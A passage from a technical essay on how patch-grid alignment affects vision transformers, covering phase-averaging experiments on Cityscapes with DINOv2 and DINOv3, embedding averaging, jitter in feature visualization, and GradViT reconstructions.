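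$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (z_k-y)^2 = (\bar z-y)^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (z_k-\bar z)^2 .$$

The last term is the disagreement between phases. If all four phases are about equally accurate and the method averages the depth values themselves, the fall from 0.6506 to 0.6277 means that disagreement accounts for about 7 percent of the squared error and that most of the error is common to all phases.

A comparison on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs, is closer to jitter. With DINOv3, a single run scored 52.90 mIoU. Averaging over four random shifts smaller than a patch gave 53.00, and averaging over four whole-pixel shifts gave 53.22. Ercan's evenly spaced phases gave 53.53, 0.31 more than the best ordinary set of shifts. These differences are too small, and come from too few experiments, to prove that even spacing matters much in general. But they suggest a simple experiment for visualization,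 in which the optimizer cycles through evenly spaced phases instead of drawing them at random.

Ercan also tried averaging the patch embeddings from the shifted images before the first attention layer. In a test that trained on computer-generated street scenes and evaluated on real ones, DINOv3's score fell from 51.94 to 44.48. It is tempting to conclude that tokens from different phases are incompatible codes, but there is a simpler explanation. The patch embedding is linear, so for the shifted patches $x_p^{(k)}$

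$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} E\,x_p^{(k)} = E\Big(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} x_p^{(k)}\Big).$$

The transformer receives exactly the tokens of a photograph with four overlapping exposures, so it unsurprisingly labels the picture badly. With jitter, the network receives one sharp image at a time.

Of the four kinds of evidence, the phase experiments are the most relevant to the missing-equivariance hypothesis because they change only the alignment between the image and the grid. They show that phase affects trained transformers, but only modestly on photographs, which makes it harder to argue that a typical feature disappears when the image moves by part of a patch. However, these tasks use many channels at once, so a stable output can hide unstable channels. The gains were also somewhat larger near object boundaries. With DINOv2 in the same street-scene test, four phases added 1.97 points within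 5 pixels of a boundary and 1.44 points overall. If optimized images behave in the same way, jitter should blur a feature's outlines before it destroys its colours and textures.

### When the grid and the feature are separate problems

Visible seams and unrecognizable features are separate problems, since an image can have either one without the other. The simplest way to separate them is to remove the seams and see whether the feature becomes recognizable. An experimenter could optimize the same target with narrow jitter, with jitter that covers every phase of the patch grid, and with narrow jitter plus GradViT's border penalty. If full jitter and the border penalty both remove the grid but only full jitter makes the feature recognizable, then averaging over phases did more than remove the seams. If neither makes it recognizable, the grid was not the main obstacle.

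GradViT's results show that an optimizer can recover a detailed image despite non-overlapping patches when the objective specifies what the image should contain. Under the same method, reconstructions from ViT-B/16 reached 15.5 decibels, compared with 11.6 for ResNet-50. Reconstructing images from training gradients is easier than activation maximization, because the gradients contain information about particular photographs. GradViT also uses statistics from a separate CNN to make its images look natural.

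Croce and Hein found that adversarial training removed DeiT-S's sensitivity to grid alignment, so a grid in an optimized image may reflect the network's training as much as its architecture.
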